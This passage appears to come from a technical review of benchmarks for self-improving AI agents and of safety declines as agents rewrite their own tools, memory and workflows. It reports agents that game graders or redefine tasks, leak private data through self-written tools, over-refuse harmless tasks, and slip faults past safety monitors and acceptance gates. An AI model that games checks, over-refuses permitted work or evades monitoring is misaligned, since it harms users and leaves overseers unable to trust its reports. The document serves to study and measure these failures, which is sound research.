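| BTRM | Trains a model to judge which of two answers is better | Score on 2,985 pairs (guessing gives 50) | 74.9 | 77.1 |
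| DPO | Trains a model on preferences between answers | Share of 413 prompts followed exactly | 42.4% | 62.2% |
| DDPO | Trains an image generator to make attractive pictures | Aesthetic score from another model | 5.84 | 17.7 |
| NPO | Makes a model forget part of its training data | Balance of forgetting and usefulness | 0.887 | 1.03 |
| DiGress | Trains a generator of molecules | Prediction error (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 |
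| Model Soup | Averages 72 image classifiers | Accuracy on 10,000 images | 68.6% | 70.1% |
| OWL | Removes 70% of a language model's weights | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 |

Because the units differ, Chi and colleagues convert each result to a scale on which an uninformative model scores 0, the original code 0.1 and a perfect result 1. A result $x$ that beats the original result $x_b$ scores

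$$0.1+0.9\,\frac{\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_b)}{\varphi(x^*)-\varphi(x_b)},$$

where $x^*$ is the perfect result and $\varphi$ puts the metric on a suitable scale. For perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, $\varphi(x)=-\ln x$ and the perfect value is 1. One submission lowered OWL's perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2. In logarithms this is a fall from 3.98 to 2.79, which closes 30% of the gap and scores 0.37. Without the logarithm, the same submission would seem to have closed 71% of the gap.

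The 290 attempts averaged 0.166, and the best system, based on Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. 124 attempts did worse than the original code, including 19 that produced no usable model. Chance explains some of the other 105, because retraining the unchanged code would give a slightly worse result about half the time.

Some of the best results may also be luck. On OPD, 25 attempts produced a model, and 20 of those models did worse than the original. The grader samples 32 answers to each of the 60 questions, so the standard error from sampling is at most 1.1 points. The best of 25 equally good models could therefore score up to 2 points above their average, about the same margin by which the best model beat the average here.

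### What the agents changed

Chi and colleagues used a language model to classify the changes in 263 submissions. Of these, 253 changed how long training ran or how often it saved the model. Only 122 changed how the model learns, for example by altering the quantity that training minimises or adding a new training signal. Those 122 submissions had an average score of 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so the changes may account for only part of the difference. The share of submissions with these changes rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 64% at the highest.

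A few agents redefined the task. On Sokoban, the submissions with perfect scores replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. They generated puzzles, labelled every step with the best move and trained the model on the labels. The result carried over perfectly to puzzles the agent had never seen. But Chi and colleagues want to measure progress on training algorithms that later models would inherit, and this method works only where a program can find the best move, so it would be little use for training a model to write essays.

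### Proxy gains and final gains

Individual tasks give some evidence of whether proxy gains carry over, though Chi and colleagues do not systematically compare proxy scores with final scores. On Model Soup, the proxy uses 2,000 images from ImageNet-V2, the test set that Recht and colleagues built, and the final metric uses all 10,000. One agent cut the time for a proxy evaluation from about 190 seconds to 0.38, so about 38,000 evaluations could fit in four hours instead of 76. Its best combination of classifiers beat the simple average by 1.45 points on the proxy images. On the final images, all 28 working submissions beat the simple average, by 0.6 to 1.5 points. Chi and colleagues do not identify this agent's submission, so the share of its proxy gain that carried over could be anywhere from less than half to all.

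The final images include the 2,000 proxy images, so if an agent gains 1 point on the proxy by luck, its final score rises by 0.2 points. BTRM's proxy similarly uses 512 of the 2,985 final pairs. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that they separate the agent from the final measurement but do not always separate the proxy data from the final data.

In OPD, the proxy and the final metric use different sets of maths questions. An agent can always submit the original code, so it presumably makes changes because they seem to help. Yet 20 of 25 models did worse than the original, which suggests that gains on the proxy often failed to carry over.

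DDPO has a different weakness. The image generator trains against the same model that gives the final aesthetic score, and only the final prompts and random starting points are hidden. If an agent finds a kind of image that this model overrates, producing such images will also raise the score on the hidden prompts. The best submission tripled the score, which could mean much better pictures or a successful exploit. The grader also reports how well the pictures match their prompts and how much they differ from one another, but neither affects the score.

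### Five levels of new tasks

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, test agents on six games, two for each of three abilities:

- Planning: Farm (growing crops on a budget) and Combat (a card game)
- Reasoning: Hero (inferring hidden rules from examples) and Sweepmine (a version of Minesweeper)
- Exploration: MC (collecting resources in Minecraft) and Astray (finding the way out of a maze)

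For most of the games, a program generates new instances from a random seed and a difficulty level.

They compared three methods of self-improvement. ACE maintains a written playbook of advice, AHE revises an agent's prompts, tools and control code, and HyperAgents can rewrite the agent's whole code repository. The language model stays the same. After each game, the method sees the score and a record of play and may revise the agent. Xu and colleagues then test whether the agent has improved at five levels, G0 to G4:

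| Level | Tested on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | Repeated games | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New instances of the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder instances | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | Another game of the same kind | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game of another kind (HyperAgents only) | 5 of 8 |

If the revisions had no effect, about half of the cases would improve by chance, and the probability that 16 or more of the 18 would improve is less than 1 in 1,000. This probability is approximate because the three methods play the same games, so the cases are not fully independent. The results for other games are close to what chance would produce. Agents therefore usually got better at the game they had practised, including harder versions of it, but the evidence that practice helped them at other games is weak.

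Scores on repeated games (G0) fell in 8 of the 18 cases, a split that could easily be chance rather than forgetting. G0 also leaves less improvement to measure than the other comparisons. At G1 to G4, Xu and colleagues compare the final agent with the original. At G0, they compare the agent that replays a game with the agent that first played it, which had often already learned from earlier games. For example, AHE averaged 1.065 on its first attempts at Combat games that it later repeated, while its original agent averaged 0.674 on new instances.

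### The share of the gap closed

Xu and colleagues measure each gain as a share of the gap between the starting score and a reference score:

$$\text{HCI}=\frac{s_a-s_b}{s_r-s_b},$$

where $s_b$ is the average score before improvement, $s_a$ the average after it and $s_r$ the reference. HCI stands for Headroom-Closed Index. For AHE on Hero, where the reference is a perfect score of 1, the results are:

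| Level | Before | After | Calculation | HCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G0 | 0.187 | 0.244 | 0.057 / 0.813 | 7% |
| G1 | 0.097 | 0.526 | 0.429 / 0.903 | 48% |
| G2 | 0.054 | 0.257 | 0.203 / 0.946 | 21% |
| G3 (on Sweepmine) | 0.150 | 0.318 | 0.168 / 0.850 | 20% |

The ratio becomes unstable when the starting score is close to the reference. On repeated Minecraft tasks, AHE fell from 0.903 to 0.728, a loss of 0.175. The starting score was only 0.097 below the reference, so the HCI is about −180%. On the harder Minecraft tasks, AHE started with a perfect score and fell to 0.600. The starting gap was therefore zero and the HCI is undefined, even though the loss was one of the largest in the study.

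In Farm and Combat, agents can score above 1 because a score of 1 represents only a plan found by a search program. The percentages at G1 imply that the reference for each of these games was HyperAgents' final score, so its HCI there is 100% by definition. If another method had scored higher, HyperAgents would have received a lower percentage for the same improvement. The reference also makes a small difference look large. HyperAgents scored 1.191 on Farm after practising on Combat and 1.179 after practising on Farm itself, but the corresponding percentages were 109% and 100%.

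Rankings changed at higher difficulty. On new Farm instances of ordinary difficulty, HyperAgents beat AHE by 1.179 to 1.080, but on harder ones AHE won by 1.069 to 0.942. AHE had scored 1.073 on the harder instances before any improvement, so it won because it started with a better agent. In the Astray maze game, the systems' ranking by improvement changed. At ordinary difficulty, HyperAgents closed 20% of the gap and AHE closed 7%. At higher difficulty, AHE closed 20%, while the gap widened for HyperAgents.

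Astray and Minecraft have five fixed test tasks each, so one task can change a game's average by 0.2. Five of the six gains at G1 on these games were smaller than 0.2, and the sixth was only slightly larger. The results table gives no margins of error for any game.

### What generated games can measure

Generating tasks reduces overfitting in at least one case. HyperAgents scored 0.772 on new Combat instances of the same difficulty after practising on a single instance, and 1.433 after practising on varied instances. On Hero, however, neither kind of practice improved on the original score of 0.100.

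Xu and colleagues reject duplicate task descriptions, but the descriptions include the random seed, so two different descriptions can produce the same game. This is a risk mainly for small games. A 5-by-5 Minesweeper board with three mines has only 2,300 possible layouts, while the middle difficulty level, with eight mines on 49 squares, has about 451 million.

Testing on new instances of the same game also does not show how narrow an improvement is. In Combat, AHE and HyperAgents each wrote a program that searches for the best way to play the cards. Such a program can handle any number of new Combat games without making the agent better at anything else. The tests on other games therefore matter, although they produced the weakest results.

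Games are a poor substitute for most real work because their rules are explicit, the number of possible situations is limited, and a program can score the result exactly. A software developer often works from a vague request, and maintainers may disagree about whether the result is acceptable. Xu and colleagues chose games because they are easy to control, and describe them as a complement to realistic benchmarks.

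The main experiment also provides little evidence about recursive self-improvement. HyperAgents was free to rewrite the part of its code that proposes improvements, but none of the changes it kept did so. In a smaller experiment on Combat, Xu and colleagues applied the method to another agent and explicitly allowed such changes. That agent scored 1.326, compared with 1.207 when that part of the code stayed fixed. This is weak evidence that changing that code helped, because it is a single comparison on one game.

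### Held-out tasks and spending limits

Practical tasks can also have a hidden test. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, asked language models to improve another agent's scaffold, which they call a harness. They divided each of four existing benchmarks into three parts:

- For 20% of the tasks, the optimiser sees individual results and full records of the agent's work.
- For another 40%, it sees only the average score.
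- The last 40% is a held-out set on a separate server, which scores only the version that the optimiser finally nominates.

The optimiser can run the equivalent of four complete passes through each of the first two parts, so at most four versions can get a complete score on the second part. The highest-scoring of four equally good versions will score about one standard error too high on average, compared with 2.5 standard errors for the best of 100. An optimiser can test more versions on fewer tasks each, but those scores are less precise. Tokens and evaluation requests are also limited, but the request limit hardly mattered. The median optimiser made eight requests, while more than half of the runs used up at least one allowance of tasks.

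Even with these limits, the best visible score was usually higher than the final score on the held-out set. Ursekar and colleagues could not tell whether this came from overfitting or from a difference between the two sets of tasks.

They report gains with the same formula as SelfImprove-Bench, but the reference is always a perfect score. This avoids a reference that depends on the competitors, but a large gain can still come from a weak starting point. Ursekar and colleagues deliberately started with simple scaffolds, and one of them did not work at all. The third column below converts the best average gain on each benchmark into a score:

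| Benchmark | Starting scaffold | Best optimised scaffold | Best existing scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 34% | 76% | 73% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 46% | 72% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench | 24% | 46% | 61% |
| GAIA | 0% | 49% | 51% |

The best optimisers made large improvements that carried over to held-out tasks. They ended up roughly level with publicly available scaffolds on three of the benchmarks, but remained far behind them on Terminal-Bench.

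### Comparing with a simple retry

Computing time spent on improving a scaffold could instead be used for more attempts at each task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two on Terminal-Bench with equal budgets. Without test results to guide them, three language models solved an average of 68.2% of tasks in one attempt with the original scaffold. The average was 72.3% when each model made five attempts and chose the one it judged best, and 67.4% when it spent the budget on revising the scaffold with AHE.

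With test results available, the gap was much wider, at 82.0% for five attempts and 69.7% for the revised scaffold. This second comparison is less fair, because the tests were also used to choose which of the five attempts to submit, and a user with a new task would not usually have such tests. A better scaffold could also help with every later task without further changes, while retries require extra attempts each time.

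To check for that benefit, Wang and colleagues used 45 tasks to revise the scaffold, 10 to choose a version and 34 to test it. The average on the 34 held-out tasks was 63.2% both before and after the revision. With so few tasks and only two runs of each, the test could have missed a real improvement of a few points.

HarnessOpt-Bench found clear gains on held-out tasks from an earlier version of the same benchmark, but this is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result. In HarnessOpt-Bench, the language model solved only 24% of tasks with the starting scaffold and more than twice as many with another existing scaffold. Wang and colleagues' models already solved 63% with a scaffold that provided only a command line, so there was less room for a better scaffold to improve the results.

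Gains were larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 when it could revise its scaffold during a game, compared with 43.3 when it made repeated attempts under the same budget. Each revised scaffold was tested on the game it had adapted to, so the result is evidence of fast learning within a game, but it does not show whether the revisions would help in another one.

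### What a hidden grader does not prevent

A grader outside the agent's reach prevents many of the exploits that BenchJack found. The agent cannot replace the scoring code or forge a test result. Unlike the agents in earlier experiments, it also cannot see the final score, so it cannot check candidates against that score or game it. But the grader can still be wrong. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that keeps a private score hidden when a task has hidden data. In one autonomous run, another agent wrote a scoring program whose score pointed in the wrong direction. Tests on known cases, an audit by a separate agent and an independent check of the result all missed the error.

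Secrecy also weakens over time. Chi and colleagues have released their graders and every scored submission, so a future language model may learn the Sokoban solution in training and reproduce it during the test. They also suggest using the benchmark to train agents by reinforcement learning. Training would then select for the final score, so it would take a different benchmark to show whether the agents had improved at designing algorithms. SelfImprove-Bench can generate new instances once the old ones are public, but a model that has learned a Combat solver will do well on those too.

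None of the four evaluations includes a fairness metric or tests whether a system becomes less safe as it improves. AI4AI-Bench scores only the ten metrics in its table, and HarnessOpt-Bench uses only each task's existing grader. SelfImprove-Bench reports game scores, and Wang and colleagues report success rates and game scores.

Mazes and card games involve no groups of people to compare. The omission matters more for AI4AI-Bench, where agents change how models judge answers and draw pictures. A model that learns to prefer answers in one dialect could pass that preference on to every model trained with it. A swap test on the BTRM task, changing names or dialect in both answers, could detect some of these problems. The benchmark could add this test after training, without giving the agent access to it.

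## Self-evolving agents: safety failures that increase as task scores rise

Other researchers have tested whether agents become less safe as they improve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts that they will if the score omits safety and safety competes with the score for resources. An agent can also become less safe simply by applying a useful lesson in the wrong situation.

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that responds to feedback on one task by writing a new rule into its own instructions. The rule helps with that task, but on a later one it leads the agent to disclose access information that the recipient doesn't need.

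### Personal assistants that rewrite their own rules

SEABench tests personal assistants that work with a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The language model stays fixed, and the agent may change one of three parts of its scaffold:

- the controller, which contains its instructions and operating procedures
- the memory, including the rules for what to store and retrieve
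- the tools and skills, which are procedures it can reuse

Each of the 48 task sequences has five learning tasks and five safety tests. During the learning tasks, the agent receives feedback on how well it completed each one and may try each one up to three times, but it never sees a safety score. Its updates to itself then stop, and it takes the safety tests, all of which it can complete safely. A second agent, which uses the same model but never updates itself, takes the same tests. Safety failures include disclosing private information, using a permission in the wrong setting, presenting a guess as fact and skipping a required confirmation.

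Das and colleagues tested three models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna) with each of the three parts, in 720 safety tests. The agents that changed themselves completed 47.2% of these tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged agents. They also had safety failures on 316 tests (43.9%), while the unchanged agents had none.

The zero largely reflects how the researchers found the tests. A language model rewrote each test up to five times, looking for a version that the changed agent failed and the unchanged agent passed. Across all the versions it tried, the changed agents had safety failures in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (about 32%), and the unchanged agents in 833 of 3,435 (about 24%). Both agents failed on 591 versions, only the changed agent failed on 514, and only the unchanged agent failed on 242, so self-modification prevented some failures as well as causing new ones.

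Even the difference of 8 points may be larger than it would be on ordinary tasks, because the researchers searched for tasks that only the changed agent would fail and did not search for tasks that only the unchanged one would fail. Das and colleagues caution that the trajectories they found may not be representative. The experiment is good evidence that an update can cause a later safety failure, but it doesn't show how often this happens in normal use.

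Changes to tools were the most dangerous, with failures on 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for the controller and 37.1% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked it to. Such failures can occur without higher task scores. Kimi K2.5 failed safety tests after changing its tools, even though its task completion rate fell by 12.5 points.

Das and colleagues also built a monitor that checks the agent's reasoning for unresolved risks. On a test set from Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to the controller or memory, but only 54.8% of those that followed changes to tools. The reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

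### Harmless experience and harmful requests

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, used existing safety benchmarks, so their results don't depend on a search for failures. Their agents stored lessons from harmless web or household tasks and retrieved the three most relevant ones at each step of a new task. The weights of the language model never changed. The table shows how often the agents behaved unsafely before and after they had these memories:

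| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
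| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

Safety got worse in all 21 comparisons, by an average of 11.9 points on BrowserART, 3.4 on Agent-SafetyBench and 7.7 on SafeAgentBench. BrowserART has only 100 harmful requests, so chance could explain the smaller changes there, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

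Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to what the memories contain. Lessons from harmless tasks cover how to finish a job but seldom when to refuse one. They examined cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most, the memory described either a general procedure, such as opening something and placing an object inside, or an action that is dangerous only in some settings, such as lighting a fire.

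In the other cases, the agent had only learned the correct output format from the memory, so it could now complete a task it had previously failed. These made up 18 to 39% of the cases on the household benchmark, depending on the model. Some of the agents' original safety was therefore due to incompetence, which any successful self-improvement would remove.

GPT-4o behaved unsafely on 51% of BrowserART requests when it used memories collected as it worked, up from 37% without them. In a control experiment that replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, which ruled out prompt length as the main cause of the increase. Retrieving more memories at a time also made agents less safe.

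The researchers then let agents learn from harmful requests as well. Memories of refusing such requests kept the rate of unsafe behaviour down, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks because they refused too often.

### Four ways to "misevolve"

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of decline "misevolution" and looks for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

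Their workflow experiment is the closest to the selection loops in the earlier cases. A search program revised a workflow for programming tasks over 20 iterations, and the researchers kept the version with the best score. That version made three attempts at each task and chose one, much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. The workflow's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 36.3% before the search to 5.6% afterwards, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

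Nothing in the new workflow looked dangerous. The step that chose among the attempts favoured detailed answers, and for a harmful request the most detailed answer can be the most harmful. Adding a safety instruction to this step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%. The comparison covers one optimised workflow, so it doesn't establish how often such a search has this effect.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it summarised strategies from three rounds of work on SWE-bench Verified. Telling the agent to treat memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. Models trained on tasks they had generated also became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original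 level.

Shao and colleagues found that eight models created or reused tools unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. They did not compare this with a rate from before the agents began making tools, so the result is evidence of a weakness but not of a decline in safety.

### Fairness over repeated rounds

Fairness has to be measured separately, because an agent that carries out more harmful requests does not necessarily treat groups of people less equally. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) measured fairness over five rounds in which a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on text it had written.

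The text consisted of short professional biographies. In some runs, the model continued the openings of biographies written by people. In others, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between the person's actual profession and a similar one. For each of 28 professions, the researchers subtracted the model's accuracy on women from its accuracy on men. They then combined the differences $d_c$ into one gap:

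$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c=1}^{28}d_c^2}.$$

The table shows this gap in percentage points. In some runs, each round continued from the previous model, and in others, each round started afresh and used the previous model only to write the text.

| Training text | Model in each round | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own continuations | Previous | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
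| Its own continuations | Fresh | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Its own biographies | Previous | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Its own biographies | Fresh | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Human biographies | Previous | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |

The gap was wider than at the start in all 20 rounds of training on the model's own text, and narrower in all four further rounds on human text. In the first row, the model's accuracy on male nurses went from 9 points below its accuracy on female nurses to 43 points below. Individual rounds are less reliable, as the gap for physicians in the same row went from 5 points to 44 and then to 12 in three successive rounds.

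Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness declines before ordinary measures of quality do. In the first row, the model did get better at predicting its training text while the gap grew, but the text changed each round and may have become more predictable. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly moved in the first round but fell from 42.1% to 39.5% by the second, so that drop would also have been an early warning.

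The third row ends close to where it began, but the model had not recovered. A model can look fairer because it has become worse for everyone, and this one's MMLU score had fallen to 24.6%, about the level of guessing, while its accuracy on professions had dropped from 80.1% to 71.7%.

The experiment also involved no selection by score, so it is only indirect evidence about self-improving systems. Related studies suggest that the outcome depends on the method of training:

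- Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism and trained each model on its predecessor's outputs. The traits usually persisted or faded. In one set of 270 trials, only 12 amplified a trait. But traits reliably grew stronger when training rewarded the model's own recent answers and each round continued from the previous model. Starting afresh each time mostly prevented this.
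- *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which political bias grew over repeated rounds even when the researchers controlled for a general decline in quality.
- *Self-Debias* (2026) made fairness part of the training target. The average across its fairness and reasoning benchmarks rose from 80.6 to 81.7 over successive stages. This combined figure doesn't separate the two properties, but it suggests that repeated self-training need not sacrifice fairness when the target includes it.
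- *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that a larger share of human-labelled examples helps to keep a model's biases stable when it trains on its own outputs.

Roe and colleagues studied behavioural traits, not fairness metrics. Neither Proskurina and colleagues nor the three safety studies measured accuracy on altered inputs, so their results do not show whether robustness declines in the same way.

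### Testing along the trajectory

A developer who compares only the first and last versions can miss problems in the versions between them. In the third row of the table, the fairness gap is almost the same in the first and last versions, but it reached 18.8 points in the second round. If each version goes into use as soon as the system accepts it, people will use the less fair versions too.

Frequent tests also help developers find the cause of a decline. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with good ratings. A single test at the end would have detected the decline, but the developer would have had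 to search 100 rounds for the cause instead of ten.

*Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) found that bias can also appear suddenly in ordinary training. They report that stopping one model's training early would have reduced its accuracy on a language test by 1.7% and improved its fairness by 92.5%. A developer can make that choice only by keeping earlier versions of the model and measuring their accuracy and fairness.

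A suite should therefore test the properties that the task score omits after every accepted change, and report the results for each version. It should also rerun tasks that earlier versions passed. Shao and colleagues tested one agent that refused harmful instructions before self-training and carried them out afterwards. An average can hide such losses. In the SEABench search, failures rose by a net 272, but there were 514 cases in which only the changed agent failed.

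### What the extra tests cost

Zhao and colleagues tested safety every 10 or 20 steps. Because repeated testing is expensive, they used 106 learning tasks instead of 812 for the web agents that learned as they worked.

The number of tests depends on the size of the decline that a developer wants to detect. Suppose that two versions take the same tests and get different results on a share $d$ of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a decline of $\Delta$ at the 5% level, a suite needs about

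$$n=d\left(\frac{2.49}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

tests. A sudden decline of 20 points, with different results on 25% of tests, requires about 40. A decline of 3 points, with different results on 10%, requires about 690. Zhao and colleagues observed a decline of roughly that size in an agent that learned over more than 800 steps.

A developer could run a short test at every accepted change and a long one occasionally. The long test should compare the current version with the original, to catch small losses that add up.

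In the Darwin Gödel Machine's \$22,000 run, benchmark tasks cost about \$5.80 each, and about 41 of the 80 new agents joined the archive. If safety tests cost the same, running 40 on each agent that joined would add about \$9,600, and each long test would add about \$4,000.

### When the safety test becomes a target

A developer who detects a decline in safety will usually want to reject the change that caused it. The safety test then becomes an acceptance gate, like the fairness gates for predicting student grades, and selection begins to favour whatever passes it. The three safety studies did not test a loop with such a gate, but their results suggest several ways an agent could pass one without becoming safer.

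The simplest way to pass the gate is to refuse more, as the agents with memories of refusals did. So the gate, like a test of attack success, has to include harmless tasks.

Another is to move the fault to a place that the test doesn't examine. In the test of Das and colleagues' monitor, 79 of the 192 outputs (41%) were harmful. The monitor would have let through 125 outputs, of which 23 (18%) were harmful. That is a useful reduction for a single check, but a system that used the monitor to choose among hundreds of changes could accumulate the faults that the monitor misses, especially those inside tools.

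Errors by a model acting as judge can build up in a similar way. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* describes a study of agents that maintain a library of skills and discard the bad ones. If the judge approves bad results too often, collecting more of its verdicts does not correct the decisions about which skills to discard. A system's own model is a particularly risky judge. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found that when language models repeatedly revised their answers, their ratings rose faster than the answers' quality.

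Das and colleagues hid all safety scores from the agent. A gate can also hide its scores and reveal only its decisions, as REUSE does. The developer can also keep a held-out set of safety tests. If results on the gate stay good while held-out results get worse, the system is probably overfitting to the gate. The held-out set no longer provides this check if the developer discards every run that does badly on it and starts again, because the developer is then using it to select runs.
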